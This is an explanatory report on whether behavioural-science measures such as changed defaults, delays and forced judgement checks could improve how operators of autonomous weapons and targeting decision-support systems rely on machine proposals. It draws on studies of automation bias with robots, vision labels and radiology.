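# Nudging and persuading the human operators of autonomous weapons: benefits, risks and ethical limits

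## Operators, autonomous weapons and the idea of a nudge

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Many armed forces nonetheless rely on an operator, the person who activates, approves, supervises or stops the weapon, to catch its mistakes. Operators make some predictable errors, such as trusting the machine when it is wrong or overruling it when it is right. Behavioural science is the study of how people actually make decisions, including how the layout of a form or screen influences them, and governments already use it in pensions policy and public health. It might improve operators' judgement through better screens, machine advice or training, but it might also be used to steer operators, whose job is to think independently of the machine.

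### Which weapons, and which operators

Much of the debate starts from the definition in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. The full definition, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduced when the directive took effect, includes even weapons that an operator can watch and override, as long as they need no further input to attack.

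The definition may change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. Within a week, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, worried among other things that a hurried revision could curtail operators' judgement over the use of force. The deadline passed in early September, but no new text had been reported by early October, so this report uses the 2023 wording.

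The directive has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons, which may attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. In practice the boundary depends on policy as much as on engineering, because the same drone can fall into either category depending on how its owner chooses to run it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", meaning that it attacks unless a person stops it. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each target, which puts the person "in the loop", meaning that the drone does not attack without approval.

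This is one reason to treat systems that only propose targets together with weapons that could attack alone. A decision support system is software that proposes targets or actions to a person who formally decides. It may not fire anything, but the operator has the same task as with the Altius, which is to look at what the machine has found and approve or reject it, often quickly. The Pentagon's assurances depend on that human decision as a safeguard, so its quality matters just as much when the machine only advises. According to a Bloomberg story that ran as NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, an official said that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The same story reported that US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes a future move to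 systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them.

### Where a person can act

Soldiers call the sequence of steps in an attack a kill chain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists the functions that machines can take over: finding, tracking and identifying possible targets, pointing them out to an operator, ranking them, timing the shot and guiding the munition (CNAS, 2021).

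A commander makes the first human decision by setting limits on the area, the duration and the kinds of target. Someone then activates the system. An operator in the loop approves or refuses each attack the machine proposes, while an operator on the loop can veto attacks that will otherwise go ahead. An operator may also be able to abort an attack already under way, provided the munition can still receive the order.

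Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, emphasises the first of these moments. She argues that training can speed up habits and rules of thumb but not careful reflection, so when machines act faster than people can follow, the reflection has to take place beforehand. Her model is the medical practice of having patients record which treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Commanders would work through a weapon's behaviour in simulations slowed to human speed, then write a similar "advance control directive" for it. Devitt proposes this method but does not settle what the legal and ethical limits should be.

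Her argument matters for anyone who wants to influence decisions for the better. People who set limits can have hours to decide, with colleagues and legal advice to help them. Small features of the screen probably have much more influence on an operator who approves single attacks, because that operator may have only a countdown and the screen to go on.

### An air-defence screen

Suppose an air-defence system protects a base against missiles and drones. During a heavy attack it proposes 1,000 engagements, and the operator has a few seconds to approve or refuse each one. In 950 cases the object is a real threat. In the other 50, or 5%, it is an airliner, a friendly aircraft or a flock of birds. The system and figures are invented, but the setting has a real parallel. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed bases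 and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as the weapons did not select people as targets. Those operators were on the loop, whereas the operator in this example must approve every engagement.

An operator who approves everything will be right 95% of the time but will fire at 50 things that nobody should fire at. Refusing everything will avoid hitting an airliner but let 950 threats through to the base. The operator has to tell the 50 from the 950. Researchers call this appropriate reliance, which means accepting the machine's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

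The usual obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. For example, the system might label an object on this screen as a hostile missile, although the height, speed and transponder code shown next to the label fit an airliner climbing out of a nearby airport. The operator might have all of this in view and still approve. Experimenters have developed ways to measure how often people make this mistake and how often they make the opposite one, rejecting the machine's output when it is right.

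Choice architecture is the way options are arranged and presented to the person choosing. The air-defence screen has a choice architecture even if nobody planned it. Its two buttons have an order and a size, the evidence is either in view or a click away, and a rule determines what happens when time runs out. A neutral screen is hard to imagine because a designer must decide whether the system fires or holds fire if the operator does nothing.

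A nudge is a change in choice architecture that predictably alters behaviour without removing options or materially changing incentives. The best-known kind is the default. When British employers began enrolling workers in pension schemes automatically, with the freedom to opt out, saving rose sharply among people who had not been saving. On the air-defence screen, a designer could change what happens when the countdown expires from "approve" to "refuse". Both buttons would still be there, and the operator's pay and orders would stay the same. The comparison with pensions is imperfect, because a worker has months to opt out, while an operator who cannot read the evidence in four seconds has no real opportunity to choose the alternative.

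Persuasion is an attempt to change someone's belief or decision by advice, reasons or appeals. Here the screen might show "Height and speed match a civil airliner. Recommend refusal." Unlike the changed default, this message gives the operator something to agree or disagree with, if there is time to read it.

A boost improves a person's own skill or knowledge, so the benefit lasts after the measure is withdrawn. After a training shift, the same screen could replay the twenty objects the operator misjudged and point out the clue that identified each one. If the operator retains the lesson, they will do better the next day on a console without this feature. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement.

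### Where the proposal came from

Very little published work connects these ideas to autonomous weapons. One starting point is Tshilidzi Marwala's *Mechanism Design, Behavioral Science and Artificial Intelligence in International Relations* (2024). Marwala, an AI researcher who became rector of the United Nations University in 2023, writes in the preface that behavioural science helps explain how individuals decide in ambiguous and complex environments. In the abstract of the sixth chapter, *Autonomous weapons*, he suggests that designers could use knowledge of how people choose in complicated and unpredictable situations to build autonomous weapons that would be likely to make more ethical judgements. His suggestion concerns the design of the weapon, and using behavioural science to influence the person who supervises it requires a separate justification.

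The closest developed application concerns nuclear weapons. Messmer, Cournoyer and colleagues wrote *Reducing nuclear weapons risk* (2023) for Chatham House, the London policy institute, working with the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural research to public policy. They observe that nuclear planning still relies on the assumption that leaders are rational, and they examine how real leaders' decisions go wrong.

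They recommend exercises to counter overconfidence. In a premortem, a group imagines that its plan has already failed and works backwards to the causes. In a calibration exercise, officials mark statements as true or false, say how sure they are, and then find out how often their certainty was misplaced. Simulations let leaders practise handling a crisis. Red-teaming assigns some members of a group to attack its reasoning, with junior staff speaking first. Most of these exercises count as boosting, as defined above, if their effects last.

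Messmer and colleagues' advice on errors is more relevant to air-defence operators, because it deals with crews who handle weapons and watch for attacks. Long, uneventful shifts dull attention, so they propose more varied duties and small surprise tests, much as airports slip mock explosives into luggage to keep screeners alert. To guard against forgetting, they prefer to make errors impossible, for instance with blast doors that lock themselves. Where that can't be done, they favour forced checks that a person must complete before going on, such as submitting a checklist before signing off a shift.

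They also recommend tuning warning systems with a receiver operating characteristic curve, which shows, for every possible alarm threshold, the share of real attacks the detector would catch and the share of harmless events that would set it off. Since the record of nuclear warning contains many false alarms and no missed attack, they conclude that detectors should be tuned towards fewer false alarms. The method applies better to the air-defence case than this conclusion does, because 95% of the alarms there are real and the same tuning could let a missile through.

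Messmer and colleagues consulted 35 former officials and experts from 13 countries, eight of them in conversations of one to two hours, and added desk research and case studies. This is a reasonable way to learn where experienced people think decisions go wrong, but it cannot show that a premortem or a checklist reduces errors, or by how much. They concede that few well-documented, unclassified cases exist and that a great many lessons have been drawn from the Cuban missile crisis. Some of the former officials also recalled how hard it was to train senior people, who did not always think they needed it. One of the simplest recommendations is to wait a night between discussing an issue and deciding it, where the situation allows, but an air-defence operator does not have that long. For that operator, the paper is best read as a list of candidate measures.

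Reframing, which means choosing words with an eye to how they will affect the decision, deserves more suspicion than the other recommendations. Messmer and colleagues suggest that advisers who present a "response" to an attack might call it an "escalation", so that leaders notice what they are about to do. They stress that the purpose is not necessarily to favour one choice over another. But in their examples, advisers who fear that a leader will fight on to save face should describe the milder course as de-escalation, while those who fear a lack of resolve should present the same course as undermining the leader's strength. The technique works equally well for either adviser and offers no way to tell which of them has read the situation correctly.

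### The central difficulty

The operator is there to judge independently of the machine, and a nudge shapes that judgement. The standard example of why independence matters in the nuclear field is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. He later spoke of a funny feeling in his gut. A console designed to make officers act on warnings more reliably would have pushed him towards treating the warning as real.

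Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed engagements are mistaken, and a red banner on the air-defence screen makes an operator who used to approve everything refuse one proposal in ten, without helping the operator see which are mistaken. The operator then refuses 100 proposals, on average 5 mistaken and 95 justified, so 19 real threats get through for every mistaken shot the banner prevents. A nudge that only shifts the operator's general willingness to fire, in either direction, is therefore a poor tool here, because the operator needs help telling mistaken proposals from justified ones.

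A more selective banner would appear only when the machine's confidence is low. This could work well for the mistakes where the machine is unsure. If it is unsure about 30 of the 50, the operator gets a useful warning 30 times. The other 20 arrive without a banner, and an operator who has learned to wait for one may look at them less carefully than before. Messmer and colleagues borrow the psychologist James Reason's picture of safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens when the holes line up. A human check adds protection to the extent that the operator catches mistakes the machine misses. Influence based on the machine's own assessment tends to make the operator miss the same mistakes as the machine.

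This does not mean designers should leave operators alone. The screen influences them anyway, and an operator who approves an attack on an airliner out of automation bias is hardly exercising independent judgement. What counts as an improvement depends on why a person is involved. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the phrase has no agreed definition. Meaningful human control, the demand that people keep enough knowledge, time and power over an attack to be the ones who actually decide on it, is no better defined. PRIO's *What kinds of human involvement are necessary* (2025) summarises the philosopher Jovana Davidovic's argument that policy cannot work until it states why humans should be involved, in what way, and over what.

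Her demand bears on nudges. If the operator is there to reduce the number of wrong attacks, a nudge that reliably does so is an improvement, as a better radar would be. But if the operator is there so that a human makes the decision and can answer for it, the same nudge may take away part of what the operator was supposed to provide, even if it reduces errors. Most armed forces would presumably say they want the operator to serve both purposes, but a designer choosing what happens when the countdown ends may not be able to serve both fully.

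## Measuring how operators rely on the machine

A designer has to find out which mistakes operators make before trying to prevent them. Most worry about autonomous weapons concerns people who trust the machine too much, but some people trust it too little. A measure that makes everyone more sceptical will make this second group's decisions worse.

In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead. If that account is right, reminding this crew to doubt the computer would have been the wrong remedy. Remedies for over-reliance can also overcorrect in calmer settings. *Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of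 interfaces for high-stakes decisions, cautions that prompting users with questions could lead them to overthink or rely on the machine too little.

### Two rates and a baseline

To measure appropriate reliance, researchers need both the share of the machine's correct proposals that the operator accepts and the share of its wrong proposals that the operator rejects. *From Text to Trust* (2025) reports the corresponding error rates, "overreliance" (the share of wrong AI answers that people followed) and "underreliance" (the share of correct AI answers that they did not follow).

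A single figure for how often the operator agrees with the machine does not show either rate. In the air-defence example, where 50 of the 1,000 proposals are mistakes, two operators could each approve 950. One might refuse exactly the 50 mistakes, while the other approves all 50 mistakes and refuses 50 proposals to engage real threats. Both agree with the machine 95% of the time, but the first makes no errors and the second makes 100.

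Counting right decisions is better but can still mislead. An operator who approves everything scores 95%, and so does one who refuses 40 of the 50 mistakes but also wrongly refuses 40 real threats. These operators make very different errors, which would matter a great deal to the base commander.

The rates also show which operators a remedy would help. Suppose a machine makes 950 correct proposals and 50 wrong ones, and an operator accepts 80% of the correct ones and rejects 90% of the wrong ones. A stern warning about machine error changes these figures to 70% and 94%. The warning prevents two mistaken shots but lets another 95 threats through. It might still be worth giving to an operator who accepts nearly every proposal.

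Neither rate means much unless we know how well the operator would do alone. An operator who ignores the machine and judges 75% of objects correctly, whether or not the machine is right about them, will accept 75% of its correct proposals and reject 75% of its wrong ones. If the machine then influences this operator indiscriminately, they will accept more of its correct proposals and reject fewer of its wrong ones.

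Some researchers therefore ask for the person's own answer before showing the machine's. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only the cases where the two answers differ, and checks whether the person switches. This separates an operator who would have approved a mistaken attack anyway from one who approved it because the machine recommended it. However, having to answer first forces people to check the case themselves, which may make them rely on the machine less than they would on an ordinary console.

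### Random advice from a robot

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports striking evidence of over-reliance in decisions to kill. In the first experiment, 135 undergraduates took part in a simulated drone mission over 12 sites. At each site they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

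Participants gave an answer and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A humanoid robot, either physically present or projected at life size, then agreed or disagreed. Participants answered and rated their confidence again, then either fired a missile or withdrew.

The robot disagreed with participants in half the trials, regardless of who was right. It had described itself as fallible and told participants that the decisions were theirs. Participants did not learn during the mission whether an answer was correct. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. They also explained that letting enemies go would lead to civilian deaths, so never firing was not a safe choice.

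Participants kept their answer 98.8% of the time when the robot agreed, but reversed 58.3% of their identifications when it disagreed. Their final choice to fire or withdraw went against their first identification in 61.9% of these cases, counting changes in both directions. First identifications were right in 72.1% of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8%, close to chance, after the robot disagreed. Whether the robot was in the room or on the wall made no measurable difference.

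The second experiment was run online with 423 adults in the United States, whose average age was 42. Some worked with an animated version of the humanoid, some with a talking machine fitted with cameras, and some with the same machine answering in a text box. When the machine disagreed with them, participants reversed 67.3% of their identifications and 66.7% of their decisions about whether to kill. The reversal rate was 65.1% with the text box and 67.9% with the humanoid, so a human appearance added little. Accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

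In both experiments, people were less willing to reverse their identification when they had first seen civilians than when they had first seen enemies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that bad advice to attack may be less persuasive than bad advice to hold fire. The overall reversal rates may therefore overstate how often operators would reverse their identifications if their machine mostly proposed attacks.

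The experiments have more serious limitations. Remembering a symbol is very different from recognising a weapon or reading a radar track, and Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend to model military targeting. They tested students and online volunteers, and they call for tests on people with relevant expertise. The experiments also included no human adviser for comparison, so they cannot show whether people defer more to a machine than to a colleague.

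It is also debatable whether the participants were unreasonable. Suppose a person who is right 72% of the time works with a robot that is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the robot will be right about 61% of the time, so a person with no strong view should switch to the robot's answer. They would disagree in four or five of 12 trials. The participants saw six disagreements, which is weak evidence that a robot is useless.

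In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. Their mistake was to believe the robot was better than they were, and the researchers had given them no way to check. A real operator may also be unable to check, since the truth about a target often comes out long after the shot, if at all.

### Working out the rates

The published totals from the first experiment contain more information than the fall in accuracy suggests. There were only two possible answers, so reversing a wrong one corrected it and reversing a right one spoiled it. If reversals had been unrelated to being right, accuracy after disagreement would have been:

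0.721 × 0.417 + 0.279 × 0.583 = 0.463, or 46.3%

The first product covers people who were right and kept their answer, and the second covers people who were wrong and changed it. The observed figure, 53.8%, is 7.5 points higher than the calculated one. Participants must therefore have reversed wrong answers more often than right ones, which the researchers' statistical model confirms.

Confidence probably explains this. Participants were less confident when their first answer was wrong, and those who were less confident were more likely to reverse their answer. Initial confidence averaged 49 out of 100 for answers that participants later reversed and 66 for those they kept. The robot had no information to offer, so any tendency to reverse wrong answers more often than right ones came from the participants' own sense of when they were guessing.

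If first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot went on to disagree, the totals imply that participants reversed about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones when the robot disagreed. In those cases, they therefore accepted about 72% of its correct advice and rejected about 47% of its wrong advice.

If we include the trials where the robot agreed with participants, the figures become roughly 91% and 34%, because people almost never questioned a robot that shared their mistake. The same behaviour can look different depending on which trials a researcher includes. With either set of trials, participants would have done better to ignore the robot.

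The second experiment does not fit this pattern. The formula gives an accuracy of 44.8%, but the observed accuracy was 41.3%, which would mean that people reversed right answers more often than wrong ones. The researchers' model for that experiment shows the opposite. The model and the observed accuracy could be consistent only if first answers had been right more than 75% of the time in the trials where the robot then disagreed, well above the 65.0% average. The discrepancy remains unexplained, so it is safer to rely on the reversal rate than on the size of the fall in accuracy.

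### Labels in a gunner's view

An Australian team gave trainee officers a task closer to operating a weapon and found no such deference. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested software that detects and labels objects on a screen. They ran their experiments at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024, with 54 trainees in the first round and 27 others in the second.

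Each trainee played a gunner with a remotely controlled weapon, covering colleagues on a reconnaissance mission from 500 metres away. Civilians in the area also carried weapons, and the orders allowed trainees to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, moved a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to shoot. In half the clips, someone in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other half, a man or a woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Of all the clips, a third carried a correct label, a third a wrong label and a third no label. The right decision was to shoot anyone who produced a weapon and spare anyone who produced a camera or phone.

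When the labels made no difference in the first round, the researchers suspected that the pictures were too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred the footage for the second. They then fitted a separate logistic regression for each round and each type of clip. This method estimates how each feature of a clip changes the odds of a right decision while holding the other features constant. The label had no statistically significant effect in any of the four models, but the object in the person's hand had a significant effect in three.

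We can also roughly compare the label results with the robot experiment if we count a right decision under a correct label as accepting the label and a right decision under a wrong label as rejecting it. The Australian report presents these percentages as results for the cabin clips alone, but they average out to its totals for all the clips.

| Experiment | Right without the machine | Correct output accepted | Wrong output rejected |
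|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues, first experiment (estimated, all trials) | 72% | 91% | 34% |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, clear footage | 78% | 79% | 76% |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, blurred footage | 67% | 69% | 72% |

The Australian rates are close to what they would be if the trainees had ignored the labels. But the experiments were small, with only about 324 decisions per model in the first round and 162 in the second, split between three kinds of label. For the cabin clips, the margin of error on the difference between correct and wrong labels is, by a rough calculation, 13 percentage points in clear footage and 19 in blurred footage. The experiments could easily have missed an effect of ten points, which would matter a great deal in combat. The trainees reported that wrong labels had harmed their decisions in 34.2% of clear clips and 45.2% of blurred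 ones.

The trainees' biggest mistake, shooting a person who held a camera, had little to do with the machine. When the label was wrong and the person wore military clothing, the model's estimated probability of a right decision in clear footage was 94% if the person held a rifle and 32% if they held a camera. In blurred footage, the figures were 87% and 20%. Most trainees therefore made the mistake in these conditions, and the researchers attributed it to the camera's unusual shape.

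Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also conclude that trainees tended to hesitate before firing. They say that in clear footage trainees were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire, and 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. These figures contradict the estimates for the camera. All the figures are consistent if 96.1% is instead the share of decisions to hold fire that were right. In that case, the trainees fired in about 68% of the clear clips, although only half the clips showed an armed person, and shot nearly four in ten of the unarmed people.

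If the share of unarmed people that gunners spared is confused with the share of their decisions to hold fire that were right, gunners who shoot too readily appear hesitant. A designer who relied on the published interpretation might therefore try to make them more willing to shoot. Giving gunners a better picture of the object, or practice with unfamiliar cameras, seems more promising. Warning them against trusting the labels would probably have achieved very little.

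### Why people deferred in one study and not the other

The difference does not seem to come from the robot's partners having a harder task. The undergraduates got 72.1% of their first answers right, and the trainees were right in 69.4% of the blurred clips, which is slightly lower. The two groups differed more in how sure they felt. The undergraduates' average confidence was 55 out of 100. The trainees overwhelmingly believed that they had decided correctly, even when they had not, and they were more confident with blurred footage than with clear footage.

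If feeling unsure makes people defer to the machine, operators will check it well only to the extent that their confidence tracks their accuracy. Fatigue can weaken that link. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition*, an experiment on detecting undersea threats, tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. Participants also received automatic cues pointing to possible targets. Their reliance on the cues was reasonably well calibrated, yet at times of day when they were alert, they performed no better with the cues than without them. Designers should therefore measure reliance and also test whether operators perform better with the machine than alone.

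The machines also intervened differently. A label appeared in the scene, and the trainee decided what to do about it. The robot contradicted participants after they had answered, and if they didn't change their answer, it repeated its objection before the missile decision. Being told "I don't agree" is harder to overlook than a wrong label beside a figure on a screen.

Finally, the trainees could notice the machine's mistakes, whereas the undergraduates never found out that the robot's answers were guesses. Half the labels the trainees saw were wrong, often visibly so, and many said they stopped trusting the software after its first mistake.

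An experiment in medicine suggests that a machine's track record can strongly affect how much people rely on it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. All of them were professionals with the mammograms in front of them, so fading memory and lack of expertise can't fully explain over-reliance.

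Reliance on an accurate machine is hard to measure because the machine rarely makes mistakes. If an air-defence system is wrong 5% of the time, researchers need about 1,000 proposals to observe 50 mistakes. Even then, if an operator rejects about half of those mistakes, the margin of error on that rate is 14 percentage points either way. Planting more mistakes would give a more precise answer sooner, but it could also teach operators to be suspicious, making them look more careful in the test than they are on an ordinary shift. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people make significantly more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

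### Evidence from military personnel

The largest recent experiments on the subject suggest that operators trust the machine too little. *Black Box Warfare*, published online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a close replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion (a reluctance to rely on a machine's output), particularly when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

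Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers behind this result, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision support system. More detailed information closed the gap. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, although he stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

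The study compares machine advice with human advice, which the robot experiments did not do, and its participants were much closer to the job. But it reports how often they approved strikes proposed by each source, not how often they accepted correct proposals and rejected wrong ones. Someone who is wary of every machine proposal will refuse good and bad ones alike. Similarly, if extra detail makes people approve more strikes, that is an improvement only if they should have approved the additional ones. Soldiers could therefore prefer human advice and still miss many of the machine's mistakes.

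Kahn and colleagues did separate correct from wrong advice in an experiment with West Point cadets, who followed wrong AI advice less often than civilians of similar age and education. But the cadets were still in training, like the Australian participants. None of these experiments tested working crews on their own console for weeks with a machine that is nearly always right. Research on people working with AI has this gap more generally. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 studies and called for research that follows such teams over time and in their real settings.

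The published percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a particular crew will behave. The conditions in which people deferred are more informative. An air-defence operator who has a few seconds, ambiguous evidence and a system that has been right all week is more like the radiologists than the Australian gunners, who had 20 seconds and could see when the labels were wrong. Over-reliance is the more reasonable initial assumption for that operator, but a commander should test this assumption on the crew before anyone redesigns the screen to prevent over-reliance.

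## Changing the screen: defaults, delays and forced checks

If tests show that an air-defence crew accepts too many of the machine's mistakes, the quickest remedy is usually to change the screen. A designer can decide what happens when time runs out, delay the machine's proposal by a few seconds, or ask operators to record their own judgement before they see it. The screen can also show how unsure the machine is and any evidence against its proposal, or vary its alerts so that operators keep noticing them. Most experiments on these measures used medical images, mock court cases, word puzzles or pictures of food. Designers can use the results to choose which measures to test on a weapons console, but not to predict how well those measures would work there.

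### What the screen has to provide

In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, written for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) argues that an interface gives operators control only if they have enough training to use it and it is usable, meaning that they can achieve their goals with it. She adds three properties from the engineering literature: observability (the operator can see what the system is doing), predictability (the operator understands how it will behave) and directability (the operator can influence it).

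An air-defence screen could have some of these properties and lack others. If it shows an object's height, speed and transponder code, the operator can observe a lot. But the operator can't predict the system without knowing whether it will fire when the countdown ends, and can't direct it if a refusal arrives after the launch. The criteria help designers find such gaps, but designers can't use them to predict whether operators will judge better, because an operator could approve every proposal on a screen that meets all of them.

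Puscas also warns against confusing a clear screen with a simple one, since a tidy display may only hide the complexity underneath. Overloaded screens are also a problem. Kahn and colleagues blame the crew of the USS Vincennes for overriding the computer, but Puscas blames too much confidence in the Aegis system and an overly complex display that made the airliner seem to be descending towards the ship. On either account, showing the aircraft's movements plainly would probably have helped.

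### A default of refusal

People tend to stay with a default because changing it takes effort and because they read it as a recommendation. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. 82% agreed when donating was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when they had to choose without a default.

On a weapons console, the default matters mainly because operators run out of time. In 2003 an American Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Puscas writes that its displays were confusing and at times incorrect, and that the operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. An operator who is still reading when the time runs out has then in effect agreed to fire. If the default had been refusal, an operator would have had to approve the launch, although one who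 believed a misleading display might well have done so.

The default also determines what kind of control the operator has. If an air-defence system asks for approval but fires when the countdown ends, the operator is in practice on the loop, however the manual describes the system. If the default is changed to refusal, the operator is in the loop.

How much a default of refusal helps depends on which proposals the operator leaves unanswered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of the 1,000 proposals expire. If they are typical, 95 are real threats and 5 are mistakes, so the default prevents 5 wrong engagements and lets 95 threats through. If operators mostly run out of time on doubtful objects, 20 of the 100 might be mistakes, and the default would prevent 20 wrong engagements and let 80 threats through. A designer should therefore look at the expired proposals separately before choosing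 a default. A rising share of expired proposals afterwards is a bad sign, because operators may be letting difficult cases expire instead of deciding them.

### A short delay

A delay lets the operator see the object for a few seconds before the machine's proposal appears, in the hope that the operator will form a view first and then compare it with the proposal. Without the delay, the proposal can act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little.

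The best-known test is reported in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). In an online experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar but healthier. A simulated AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants had no help, while others saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The rest faced one of three obstacles: waiting 30 seconds for the suggestion, answering before they saw it, or pressing a button to see it. The researchers analysed the three obstacles as one group, and a further comparison found no significant differences between them.

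| Participants' help | Found the right ingredient, all meals | Found it when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Suggestion behind an obstacle | 57% | 27% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the obstacles more than tripled the share of right answers, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Over all the meals, the obstacles made no significant difference to the share of right answers. The AI was wrong in three of the twelve meals, so these averages imply that when it was right, the share of right answers fell from about 72% to about 67%. This rough calculation suggests that the obstacles helped participants catch more of the AI's mistakes but led them to make worse use of its good advice.

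People did not find the task harder with the obstacles, but they rated the system as more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the screens they liked and trusted least, so a crew's preferences are a poor guide to which screen protects it from the machine's errors.

On a weapons console, the main drawback of a delay is the queue it creates. Suppose a new proposal arrives every five seconds and the operator takes four seconds to deal with each. A two-second delay raises that to six. After ten minutes, 120 proposals have arrived and the operator has answered 100, so the next one will wait two minutes. If that proposal is to intercept an incoming missile, the wait amounts to refusing it.

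A delay could even strengthen the anchor if it uses up the time that operators need to weigh the proposal. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that AI advice influenced experts assessing pathology images more strongly under time stress. If an operator has eight seconds in total and waits four for the proposal, only four remain to question it. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) gave people 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for decisions about student data and included trials in which the AI was wrong but participants knew enough to correct it. A crew trial could use the same design, with shorter times, to test the effect of a delay.

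When operators have too little time during an attack, it may be better to make decisions beforehand. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, argue that control is meaningful only when a person has enough time and information. They propose making moral decisions in advance as far as possible and leaving adjustments for the last moments, though they accept that people who decide early know less about the situation. For example, a commander could require a delay for objects in a civil air corridor but not for those approaching the base at the speed of a missile.

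Response times can show when a delay has stopped working. If operators give most approvals just after the button becomes active, they are probably waiting for the button rather than looking at the object.

### Recording a judgement first

A forced check requires the operator to do more than wait. An air-defence operator, for example, might have to press "threat" or "not a threat" before seeing the machine's proposal. The operator has to examine the evidence to answer, and any disagreement with the machine then becomes obvious. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) recounts that doctors and pilots have long used related devices, such as checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis.

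In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested whether the timing of an AI's assessment affected radiologists' diagnoses. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked each X-ray for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment immediately, and eight recorded their own diagnosis first. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for the second group.

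On the images whose correct reading was least disputed, the radiologists who answered first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others, but 94% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 96%. With so few participants, either difference could be due to chance. If the differences are real, answering first improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong in more than a third of cases. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but times varied too much to rule out that the check slowed the radiologists down.

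The eight radiologists revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those where they and the AI had disagreed. They may have felt committed to an answer once they had recorded it, which would make them less likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

People without professional training were more easily swayed. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain judged three mock criminal cases with help from a supposed AI, which was wrong about the last one. Of those who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged it afterwards. But the first group then saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change their answer. Only 43.2% were right at that point, not significantly better than the 34.2% among people who saw the AI's assessment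 first. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, also found no difference at this stage.

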